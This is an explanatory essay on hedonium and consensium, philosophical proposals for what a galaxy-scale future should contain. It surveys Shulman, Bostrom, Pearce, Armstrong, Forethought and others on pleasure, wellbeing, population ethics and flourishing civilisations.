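# Hedonium, consensium and the dispute over what a galaxy-scale future should produce

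## What the two words mean and why whole galaxies are at issue

Hedonium and consensium are things a civilisation controlling whole galaxies might make out of them. Hedonium is matter and energy arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Consensium is whatever good best satisfies the values a group of people share. Writers on the long-term future use the words to discuss what a very large future should contain and how people who disagree about that might reach an agreement.

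Both words concern the choice of what to do with a distant galaxy that its owner will never visit. Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor imagine a million such owners in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Each owner could fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves ("self-sims"), which nobody else cares about, or with something that everyone values at least a little. Because the owners will never visit, the usual reasons for wanting resources, such as comfort and security, hardly apply, and most of what they can get out of the decision is moral or ideological.

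### A content and a role

Carl Shulman (2012) coined the older word, hedonium, in the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* It means "computronium", a lump of technologically mature computing hardware, optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy. He called its opposite, optimised for pain, dolorium. Some people say "utilitronium" for hedonium, but according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, that word can also cover whatever a utilitarian takes to be ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

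The word "consensium" is fourteen years newer than "hedonium" and was modelled on it, according to a footnote in the Forethought paper. "Hedonium" names a specific content, pleasure, and would still be hedonium if nobody wanted any. "Consensium" instead names a role, much as "the winning candidate" does, so one has to know what the people in question value to find out what fills it.

Hedonium could therefore turn out to be consensium. If a society's members agree only on the value of pleasure, hedonium best satisfies their shared values, but if they agree only on the value of friendship and knowledge, something else does. Hedonium is thus a candidate for consensium rather than a strict rival to it. The leading alternative candidate is a flourishing civilisation, a society of beings whose lives contain many goods, such as joy, love, knowledge, freedom and achievement.

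The contrast is slightly less clean than this suggests. Nobody knows which physical arrangement yields the most pleasure, so "hedonium" is also partly a description of something not yet identified. The same footnote defines it as the good that best satisfies hedonic utilitarianism, the moral view on which only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. That standard is fixed, and the remaining questions are about engineering and the science of consciousness. The standard for consensium can itself change, so what counts as consensium may be different if a million new members join the group or the existing members reflect for a century.

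If people's values diverge completely, there is no consensium. Whatever fills that role also isn't necessarily good. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as goals that people might conceivably share.

The 2026 paper uses "consensium" in two senses. In its opening example the owners can make "perhaps hedonium or civilizations of happy, flourishing people", and either would count as consensium, so the word names a role that anything the whole group values somewhat can fill. A few pages later, in a worked model, it means something specific, new civilisations full of flourishing, adventure and beauty. The shift doesn't affect the paper's arithmetic, which needs only the premise that everyone values consensium somewhat. But it makes the claim "everyone values consensium" ambiguous. In the first sense, the claim is true by definition wherever a group shares any values, while in the second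 it is a prediction about what people will want, and it could be false. The first sense is enough to argue for pooling resources, but confidence that the pooled resources would produce flourishing civilisations depends on the prediction being true.

### Wellbeing, numbers and satiation

Whether hedonium is a good use of a galaxy depends heavily on what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, set out the three main accounts in moral philosophy:

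- **Hedonism**: how well a life goes depends only on its pleasant and unpleasant experiences.
- **The objective list view**: things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better in themselves, besides any pleasure they bring.
- **Preference satisfaction**: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, in some sense of "want" that needs spelling out.

The three theories mostly recommend the same things in ordinary life, since money, education and health help people on any of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this agreement as an accident of present circumstances, and they seem right. A civilisation that can design minds from scratch could build what they call "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist would find nothing missing from such a life, though an objective-list theorist would think it lacked almost everything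 good. A hedonist may in turn object that a galaxy of learned, striving, sociable people uses resources that could have produced more bliss. The preference-satisfaction theory differs from both. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the possibility that optimising a life ever harder for pleasure would end in an undifferentiated state with few meaningful preferences left to satisfy.

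A theory of wellbeing doesn't settle how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, however many beings share it. A billion beings with a wellbeing of 10 each have a total of 10 billion, while twenty billion beings with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 20 billion, so the second population is better. Someone who accepts both hedonism and the total view will want the galaxy's energy to produce as much pleasure as possible, regardless of how many minds experience it. This is why hedonium is defined in terms of pleasure per unit of energy.

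The last two terms, linear and satiable, describe how much a person values having more of something they already have. With a linear preference, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. With a satiable preference, further resources eventually add little or no value. Suppose three owners each choose between 25 galaxies for certain and a coin toss that yields either 100 galaxies or none. They differ only in the value they put on having *x* galaxies, and the three formulas for that value are of a kind used in Forethought's models.

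| Value of *x* galaxies | 25 for certain | Coin toss for 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 25 | 50 | the coin toss |
| √*x* (diminishing) | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| *x* up to 1, then no more (satiated) | 1 | 0.5 | 25 for certain |

The third owner has everything they want after one galaxy and would give away the other 24 for very little.

Linear preferences can be selfish. One person might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, and another might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. In a footnote, Forethought gives two arguments for being linear about the good in particular. One appeals to separability, the principle that the value of doing good here does not depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. Given some standard technical axioms, only views that are linear in population size, at a given level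 of wellbeing, satisfy that principle. Anyone who thinks variety matters in itself will reject separability, so this argument persuades only people who already find the principle compelling.

The other argument applies even to people whose concern for the good does level off. Suppose the universe already contains as much good as a trillion well-used galaxies, and someone values the total at its square root. One more galaxy adds about 0.0000005 to the value, and two more add about 0.000001. The curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so the person should behave as though their preference were linear. The argument fails for someone who cares only about the difference they themselves make, because their curve starts at zero.

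If an owner has any linear preference, it will tend to take up most of the budget, because the satiable wants are met early. Present behaviour offers only doubtful support for this. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates total billionaire wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and billionaire philanthropy at about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. Great wealth has evidently not satisfied billionaires' other wants. Still, a billionaire is a poor model for someone who owns a galaxy, and Forethought treats the figure as weak evidence.

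### Where the galaxies come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to set the scale of the discussion. Stars are now wasting their energy heating empty space, and Bostrom (2003) asked in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives that energy could have supported.

Bostrom's estimate starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. The resources of one star could power about 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second, using technologies he thought others had strongly argued were feasible. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes some 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> every second.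 For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom repeated the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second. He did not claim that any of these numbers were precise, and his argument needed only that they be huge.

Counting lost lives as lost value requires three moral assumptions. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considered a weak assumption for such a capable civilisation. The evaluation must be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. And it must not discount future welfare. Bostrom allowed that the last two need not hold for everything of value, as long as they hold for some significant component of the good. The argument does not assume hedonism, and he wrote that it also works with a thicker idea of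 welfare that includes meaningful relationships, noble character and aesthetic appreciation. It therefore gives admirers of both hedonium and flourishing civilisations a reason to care about distant galaxies, but gives no such reason to the satiated owner in the table, who loses nothing if the other galaxies go unused.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but in line with his conclusion, later writers typically use it to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*.

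Hedonium and consensium bear on whether a future is "flawed" because they are proposals for what it should contain. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect. On a linear view of value, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, provided the other galaxies did not go to extremely good ends anyway. A poor choice of contents could also lose most of the possible value. Filling all 20 billion galaxies with something a tenth as good as the best available use would lose as much as using 2 billion perfectly and leaving 18 billion empty.

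Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use is probably far better than the next best. They expect the value of different uses to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with personal wealth or the citations of scientific papers. Their direct evidence is slight. It includes a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence about human memory and perhaps about human experience, but very little about minds that nobody has built. For a hedonistic utilitarian, the gap follows almost from the definitions. Shulman observed that to such a person even computronium optimised for other tasks would seem to matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium. By that standard, using the resources to run Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people would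 waste nearly all of their potential value if those people led ordinary human lives.

### Three senses of "universal good"

People on every side of this dispute tend to call their candidate a universal good, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that all humans value the thing, that minds of every kind value it (including aliens and AI systems), or that it would be good even if nobody valued it. The third claim belongs to moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks.

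Forethought notes that humans might all prize the wellbeing of human-like minds, even if other minds could feel more joy from the same resources. A consensus among all minds has a different weakness: any civilisation needs knowledge and survival to get going, so civilisations everywhere may come to value them for their own sake. MacAskill raised this worry in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. If positive conscious experience is what matters, following such a consensus would mean devoting galaxies to things that are useful only as means.

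Few people may want what is good regardless of who values it. *Convergence and Compromise* holds that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. But many people might place at least a little value on the impartially best use of resources, whatever it is, and a consensus good only requires everyone to value it a little.

Consensium is always relative to some group, such as all humans or all minds, and evidence for it is evidence about what that group values. Hedonium's defenders often have in mind the realist claim that pleasure is good regardless of who values it. The objection that most people would hate a galaxy of hedonium doesn't bear on that claim, though their opposition may well determine whether anyone builds one.

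## Hedonium: matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible

Shulman came to hedonium through a question about efficiency. If pleasure is what matters, the value of a future is the amount of pleasure its energy produces, and he argued in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that life on Earth does very badly by that measure. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. Almost all of it misses the Earth, living things capture a little of what arrives, and nervous systems use a little of that. Eight billion human brains running at 20 watts each use 160 billion watts, roughly one part in 2.4 quadrillion of the Sun's output.

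Brains are also unlikely to be the most energy-efficient way to run a mind. Shulman expected very efficient computers to emulate animal nervous systems, reproducing in software what the neurons do, with much less energy. Most of an emulated brain's computation would still go to functions other than pleasure, such as balance, face recognition and planning. So the last step is to keep only the features of the software that pleasure requires.

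In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal. The AI might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and executive function (the planning and control of behaviour). It might also model that circuitry coarsely, store the results of common computations in a lookup table, and let many minds share most of their machinery. It would take any shortcut that its own definition of pleasure allowed, so the outcome would depend on that definition. If pleasure turned out to require memory, for example, the AI would have filled the universe with machinery that feels no pleasure.

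Shulman used *H* for hedonium's yield in "hedons per joule", where a hedon is a unit of pleasure. A hedonistic utilitarian can then approximate the value of a settled galaxy as the energy spent on hedonium times *H*, minus the matching figure for dolorium. Shulman expected that dolorium would, by default, produce as much suffering per joule as hedonium produces pleasure.

The largest assumption here is that computation can produce feelings. Shulman took this for granted, as many writers on the subject do, but David Pearce, a British philosopher who has campaigned since the 1990s for the abolition of suffering, disagrees. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, a 2025 interview by Ludwig Raal, Pearce denied that any classical digital computer could be a unified mind, because none can solve the "binding problem" of combining many separate processes into a single experience. If Pearce is right,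 hedonium would have to be something other than computronium, perhaps a kind of living tissue, and nobody has estimated what resources that would require.

The argument also requires that pleasure can exist without most of the rest of a mind, and that all kinds of pleasure can be compared on one scale. Without a common scale, "the most pleasure" has no definite meaning.

### How many brains a galaxy could run

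A rough calculation shows the scale of what Shulman had in mind. Take a large galaxy's starlight as 10<sup>37</sup> watts, and suppose that a civilisation captures all of it and spends all of it on minds. If nothing more efficient than a 20-watt human brain is possible, the number of brains it can run at once is

10<sup>37</sup> ÷ 20 = 5 × 10<sup>35</sup>,

or about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for every person now alive. Bostrom's older estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people per star gives a similar answer, 10<sup>36</sup>, for a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

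Better computers would raise the number, and thermodynamics limits how far. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature at which the computer sheds its heat. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules. Take Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for a human brain, and assume that each operation erases exactly one bit. One brain's worth of computation then needs 2.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> watts, about three millionths of a watt, and the galaxy could run

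10<sup>37</sup> ÷ (2.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>42</sup>.

The answer moves a long way when the assumptions do:

| Assumptions | Brains' worth of computation at once |
|---|---|
| 3 kelvin, 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, one bit erased per operation | 3.5 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| The same at room temperature (300 kelvin) | 3.5 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| The same at 3 kelvin, with 1,000 bits erased per operation | 3.5 × 10<sup>39</sup> |
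| The same at 3 kelvin, but a brain needs only 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | 3.5 × 10<sup>44</sup> |

Under its assumptions, the figure in the top row is an upper bound, not a realistic target. A computer at 3 kelvin has to radiate its heat into a sky at 2.7 kelvin. Radiating 10<sup>37</sup> watts across so small a difference would take a surface with the area of a sphere nearly 80,000 light-years in radius, which is wider than the bright disc of the Milky Way. However, the limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in theory exceed the figure.

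These figures measure computation in brains' worth, not pleasure, and a brain's worth of computation spent on forecasting the weather presumably yields no pleasure. Converting computation to pleasure requires *H*, and the calculation gives no information about *H*. Stripping a mind down to its reward circuitry might multiply the yield of pleasure by a thousand or reduce it to zero.

### What nobody knows how to specify

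Someone who wanted to build hedonium today wouldn't know what in the brain to copy. Experimenters found that rats able to stimulate their own mesolimbic dopamine system will press a lever until they collapse from exhaustion, and the regions involved became known as "pleasure centres". Pearce remarked to Raal that "desire centers" would probably be more accurate. A civilisation that filled a galaxy with simulations of that circuit might therefore produce mostly desire, with very little pleasure.

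Philosophers disagree about the concept of pleasure as well as its mechanism. Some think pleasure is a feeling, but a hot bath, a good joke and a finished proof don't seem to have a feeling in common. Others think these are all pleasures because we like or want them while we are having them. But if liking need not feel like anything, a state that felt exactly like agony would count as pleasure as long as whoever was in it had the right attitude to it. If liking does have a characteristic feel, the second view also has to find a feeling that such different pleasures share.

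In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues for dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds with nothing else in common can still differ in volume. Hedonium requires something like this to be true, because maximising pleasure per joule requires a single quantity to maximise. If dimensionalism is true, that quantity exists, but we would still have to find out which physical arrangement scores highest on it.

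Some philosophers hope that the remaining questions are ordinary scientific ones. Illusionists about consciousness accept that pains hurt but deny that experiences have a private, indescribable essence beyond what the brain is doing. For them, explaining how pleasure works in the brain would explain what pleasure is. They would still have to decide which part of the process matters. People enjoying themselves often laugh, for example, while many animals do not, so an illusionist must say whether the disposition to laugh is part of what is worth maximising or only accompanies it in humans.

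Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He begins with a deliberately crude program that keeps a variable named "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats to itself that it has ultimate happiness. If "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings in English, the program would be unchanged, but anyone who took its labels at face value would have to call it supremely miserable. A change in English cannot alter how anything feels, so the labels are not evidence that the program is happy.

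Armstrong's remedy requires the program's internal symbols to be grounded, meaning that they connect to the world or to each other so richly that only one reading of them makes sense. Three kinds of evidence would count: the system predicts things successfully, its web of symbols fits only one sensible interpretation, and its states behave in characteristic ways that the programmers did not put in by hand. These requirements accumulate quickly. Suppose the blissful experience includes building on the memory of an earlier happy moment. A line of code that merely points to a stored memory is not enough, because someone could change what is stored there without touching the program. The system has to form, retrieve and use memories each time it runs.

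Expectation is even harder to include, because a state counts as an expectation only if events can surprise the agent that has it. It should therefore sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. In a program that runs identically a trillion times, the expectation is right every time or wrong every time, so Armstrong thinks it is no longer an expectation. To pass his tests, hedonium would have to consist of many varied agents that explore, choose and interact, made as happy as possible. He would probably not object to a universe of such agents, though he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

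Commenters on the post replied that Armstrong had confused the question of what makes a symbol meaningful with the question of what makes a state feel good. A mouse might be as happy as a person despite having a far simpler mind. Another commenter pointed out that filling the universe with human brains under constant electrical stimulation could produce plenty of real pleasure but hardly any worthwhile experience. Armstrong answered that if such people never used their memories, so that a lobotomy would change nothing, one could ask whether they were already lobotomised.

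The commenters have the better argument, at least for the simplest pleasures. Armstrong's examples are all states that are about something, such as a memory or an expectation. Pearce observes that orgasmic bliss lacks an "intentional object", the philosopher's term for what a mental state is about, and a feeling about nothing has no reference to get wrong. But part of Armstrong's worry still applies to such feelings. We can tell pleasure from pain in animals partly because they seek more pleasure and avoid pain. A mind left with nothing to seek or avoid would do neither, so its builder would need some other way to tell that it was in bliss.

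### One vast mind or many small ones

Even with a pleasure meter, a builder would have to choose the size of the minds. The best size depends on how fast a mind's energy use rises with the intensity of its pleasure. Suppose, for illustration, that running a mind takes 25 units of energy and that giving it pleasure of intensity *x* takes a further *x*². A mind at intensity 1 yields 1 hedon for 26 units, or about 0.04 per unit. At intensity 10 the yield is 10 for 125, or 0.08. The best choice is intensity 5, which yields 5 for 50, or 0.10 per unit. On these numbers, a galaxy of moderately happy minds would produce more pleasure than a galaxy of ecstatic ones using the same energy. If the energy needed for extra intensity rose more slowly than the intensity itself, the best design would be one enormous mind.

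Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, applied this kind of reasoning to the spread of hedonium through space. If each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last, machines meant to maximise total welfare should produce mediocre experiences on each planet and use the resources saved to reach more planets. This conclusion weakens if time is finite, because expansion then has diminishing returns too, and the machines should bring each place closer to its peak. So the total view and hedonism together don't necessarily imply that the machines should produce the intense bliss that the word "hedonium" suggests.

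People who agree about ethics could still disagree about what to make of a galaxy. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, describes two people who both become classical utilitarians, accepting hedonism and the total view. To want the same future, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is and on which sizes and types of brain or other structure produce it most efficiently. Even if they also agreed that minds are computations, they could disagree about which experiences are best. The candidates include experiences that nobody has ever had and some that nobody could have while remaining the same person.

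Forethought raises this problem assuming that moral realism is false. Nothing about the experiences themselves would then determine which is more valuable, and each utilitarian might reasonably regard the other's galaxy as mostly wasted. If realism is true, one of them may be right, but they would face the same practical difficulty until somebody found out which.

### The case for making it

The simplest case for hedonium builds on ideas many people already half believe. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post written for effective altruists, starts from the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" and concludes that the goal is to convert as much of the universe's "unthinking matter" as possible into the state with the most pleasure per unit of mass. Self-replicating spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes, would spread at nearly the speed of light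 and convert whatever they met.

Competition might defeat such plans. A commenter on Shulman's post expected natural selection among spacefaring groups to favour those that used their resources to reproduce, leaving little for pleasure. An advocate can fairly reply that a group could expand as fast as any rival, produce no pleasure on the way, and convert its territory to hedonium once there is nowhere left to go. This would not help against rivals who attack later, but it removes most of the disadvantage of having hedonium as a goal while groups are still expanding.

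The LessWrong post *Hedonium is AI alignment* makes a more ambitious argument. It tries to show people who don't believe in objective moral truths that they already want hedonium. Its central idea is "value conflation", in which people who care about happiness come to care about the things that usually accompany it. The post compares this to someone who has only ever seen $1 bills and so judges a heap of money by its size, picking the bigger heap even when the smaller one consists of $100 bills. The post argues that disliking hedonium is the same kind of mistake.

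The post argues that being human often accompanies pleasure but isn't what matters. If our descendants evolved over a million years into a new species, *Homo futuris*, most people would still care how they fared. The post treats variety the same way. Five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall sounds better than ten seconds on the beach, even if we are told that every moment is equally pleasant. The post attributes this to our imagining a small thrill at the change of scene, which would make the moments unequal. It ultimately argues that a lifetime of maximal bliss spent staring at a blank wall is preferable to an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class life.

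The examples are good, and they show that some distaste for hedonium comes from imagining it badly, because people who picture the wall tend to picture being bored. But the argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "valence". It defines a moment's valence by how much you would prefer to live that moment again. Somebody might most want to relive the hour in which they finished a difficult book, tired and only moderately cheerful. By this definition, that hour has higher valence than bliss in front of a wall, and maximising valence for that person would not produce anything resembling hedonium. The conclusion follows only if "valence" means pleasure, but whether everyone wants as much pleasure as possible is the question in dispute.

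The post argues more formally that a full account of everyone's experiences is a full account of reality, so the value of a whole must be the sum of the values of its moments. This inference has a gap too, because a full list of experiences also determines how they relate to one another, including whether they are all alike. Someone who values variety can therefore accept the premise and reject the conclusion.

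### Utilitronium and gradients of bliss

Pearce's discussion is more ambivalent. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), he describes a "utilitronium shockwave" of probes that convert our galaxy into utilitronium (here, another name for hedonium), then the neighbouring galaxies, then the local supercluster, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. He believes classical utilitarians are committed to working for this, even if it is thousands of years away.

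Almost everyone finds the prospect unappealing, and Pearce asks whether they should. He suspects that people chiefly fear losing themselves, because a cloud of undifferentiated bliss wouldn't be them. But nobody complains that orgasms last too long, he argues, or regrets the brief loss of self that comes with them. He also asks whether anyone experiencing a far greater, endless ecstasy would want it to stop. They probably wouldn't, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. An addict in the middle of a high may not want it to stop either, and people ordinarily judge such states from outside as well as from within.

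In practice, Pearce recommends life "animated by gradients of intelligent bliss". Minds would still have better and worse moments, but the worst would be far better than anything people feel today. He described the present human range to Raal as running from −10 to +10 and imagined engineering a range from +70 to +100. Falling from +100 to +70 would then warn people away from harmful things, such as a hot stove or a bad marriage, as pain does now.

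BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay on one of Pearce's websites, gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind this. It responds to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who compared emotion to a compass and warned that a compass stuck on north is worthless. The essay accepts the comparison and points out that information lies in differences. A creature needs to feel better when things go well than when they go badly, but the signal works equally well whether both feelings are miserable or both are wonderful. Hyperthymic people, whose moods are unusually high, offer some evidence for this, because they still have better and worse days and still pursue the activities they like best.

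That is a strong argument against the view that happy beings need suffering for contrast or guidance, but a much weaker reason to prefer gradients to hedonium. Uniform bliss cannot guide behaviour, but hedonium would not need to act, because other machines could collect energy for it and repair it. The same essay concedes this point when it says that a traveller who has arrived no longer needs a compass, and that a civilisation might hand the unpleasant and mediocre parts of life over to smart machines.

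A strict hedonist would also consider gradients wasteful. Suppose hedonium stays at +100 and Pearce's posthumans average +85, which is a small loss. If perception, memory and reasoning also take up 99% of a posthuman's energy, hedonium yields about 118 times as much pleasure per joule. The 99% is invented, and nobody knows the true share, but for a hedonist the energy used to run a complete mind is likely to matter far more than the occasional dip in mood.

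Pearce suggests a compromise that he calls "theoretically inelegant". The shockwave would start outside the region where posthumans live, leaving a tiny region of minds with gradients in a universe of utilitronium. He expects few objections, because someone who heard that a rock on the far side of the Moon was about to become blissful would most likely not mind. People may well object more to converting twenty billion galaxies, particularly if they want to use them for something else.

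Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who gives relieving suffering priority over creating happiness, and he does not advocate hedonium. In the interview with Raal, he cites the "hedonium shockwave" as an apocalyptic consequence of classical utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians often object that negative utilitarianism seems to favour destroying the world, and he wants to show that their own view also implies destroying it.

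### A substance or a population of beings

Much of the disagreement about hedonium comes from people picturing different things. LessWrong's wiki, which also calls it "orgasmium", defines it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. An older LessWrong discussion distinguishes this from utilitronium, which one contributor took to be matter optimised for its creator's utility. Utilitronium in that sense need not be sentient, but orgasmium must be, because it has to feel the bliss itself.

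In *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?* (2025), Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism, says he thinks the word "hedonium" has done harm because it sounds like a thing that doesn't matter, when it is supposed to name the most valuable sentient being there could be. He proposes to call such beings "Welfareans". He assumes that the value of welfare adds up roughly linearly and that nothing is morally special about the human species. From these premises he infers that the best universe probably contains some other kind of being, much happier than humans or with much richer experiences, and that such a universe would be far better than a universe of humans.

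Dickens expects the Welfareans to lose out. They don't exist, so they can't speak up for their own interests in a good future as humans can. Most people would happily leave distant space to them, but the minority who want to fill it mostly prefer something else, such as their own descendants or members of their own religion. He guesses that Welfareans will end up with a tiny share of space, and that the future will be less than 1% as good as it could have been.

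One commenter objected that a billion runs of the same wonderful experience are surely not a billion times better than one. Dickens disagreed, but replied that his case doesn't depend on whether copies add value, because there might be room for 10<sup>40</sup> beings who all have different experiences, the worst of them only slightly worse than the best. This reply requires a large enough range of excellent experiences, which he offers as a guess from combinatorics.

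The new name also has a slightly different meaning. Dickens chose it partly to avoid committing himself to hedonism, and a Welfarean is whatever being has the most welfare, whatever "welfare" turns out to mean. Welfareans may have no friends, projects or knowledge if hedonism is correct, but they have all three if the objective list view is correct, and "hedonium" would then be the wrong name for them. A hedonist who adopted the new word said in the same discussion that he didn't expect the creatures to resemble persons, since he saw no reason for them to age, learn or grow tired of anything.

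Calling hedonium a "substance" suggests that nobody is there to feel anything, which is false if hedonium works as intended. "Being" suggests somebody with a life, but hedonium might consist of disconnected moments that belong to no life. That possibility is the main complaint in *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*. Pleasure is currently a reasonable stand-in for happy lives, because only creatures with lives feel it. Technology would eventually make it possible to produce pleasure without "anything remotely like a happy life", and anyone still maximising pleasure would then be aiming at a world of little value.

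A hedonist can answer that lives were only ever valuable for the pleasure in them. But a hedonist can also accept part of the complaint, because what wellbeing consists in is a separate question from what a thing must be like to have any. One can hold that only pleasure makes a life go better and also that only a creature that persists through time has a life to be made better. A hedonist who held both views would want memory and some span of continuous existence even if both lowered the pleasure produced per joule, and the result would be a good deal closer to a population than to a material.

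## Civilisations of flourishing beings

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a modest version of a flourishing civilisation, which they call "common-sense utopia". It has a hundred billion inhabitants at any time, all wonderfully happy, who can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they pick their communities from a wide range of cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

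Someone could be content with this future without holding an elaborate moral theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "easygoing liberalism", the attitude that people should get to live the lives they want and that it matters little which lives those are. Someone with this attitude would need little more than abundance and freedom to be content with the future.

However, common-sense utopia doesn't need a galaxy. A hundred billion people would need 10<sup>15</sup> watts if each used ten kilowatts, roughly what an American uses today for all purposes. A large galaxy's 10<sup>37</sup> watts of starlight could support 10<sup>22</sup> societies of that size. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than one guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this verdict can seem fanatical. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025)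 suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. The serious rival to hedonium is therefore a galaxy full of flourishing societies.

The members of these civilisations need not be biological. Digital people could live together in virtual worlds and might use far less energy than ten kilowatts each. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways such a society could look prosperous but go wrong. Its members might be property, as software is now. If switching one off counts as a death, deaths would occur on an enormous scale. Digital people with full voting rights could soon outvote everyone else because they multiply faster. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might regard that as the loss of almost everything.

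Philosophers also disagree about whether such citizens would be conscious. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of those who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. On another question, 54% thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill them. That is a reason against moving existing people into a digital civilisation, but not against creating new people there.

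### What a good life needs besides pleasure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, gave the name "Fun Theory" to the study of what would make a very good future worth living in. It grew partly out of a complaint about traditional utopias. According to the wiki entry *fun theory*, people who imagine a future of constant peace and rest quickly conclude that nobody would want to live there.

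Yudkowsky condensed his advice into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), written for novelists as well as futurists. He tells them to picture a typical day some months into the imagined future, because an exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that work is over but might be bored two months later. In his account, good lives are free of drudgery but still contain difficult challenges and new things to learn, and they improve over time in ways that people can't fully predict. People make and do things by their own skill instead of pressing buttons that do everything. Their choices have lasting consequences, so life isn't a series of unrelated video games. They aren't overshadowed by vastly superior minds, and they don't have to compete with billions of others for recognition, since our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty. Above all, they need one another, and Yudkowsky warns against making life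 simpler by supplying artificially perfect partners.

A hedonist could read these laws as instructions for keeping human brains entertained. Some of them allow for changing the brain instead of the world. For example, people wouldn't mind being unnecessary if someone altered their emotions. If the purpose of challenge and novelty is enjoyment, a mind that enjoyed everything could do without them. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities, and he thinks that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. So he would consider it a loss if a mind could no longer be bored, however much it enjoyed itself.

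In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues more generally that human values have many dimensions, and that removing a single one could leave a future with almost no value. For example, a civilisation that lost only boredom might replay one highly optimised experience for ever, while one that stopped caring about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a good life.

Moorhouse and MacAskill express a similar idea with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If five factors are each 0.9, the future is worth 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.05, the value falls to 0.03, even though the other four are still 0.9. When all five vary randomly between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

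The multiplication is an assumption, and some cases support it better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people with severe depression whose lives otherwise go well, but whose overall wellbeing may be far below the best. Depression stops people enjoying everything else they have, though, so a hedonist would expect the same result. A society of happy, free clones is better evidence for multiplying, because nobody in it feels bad and many people would still think it falls far short.

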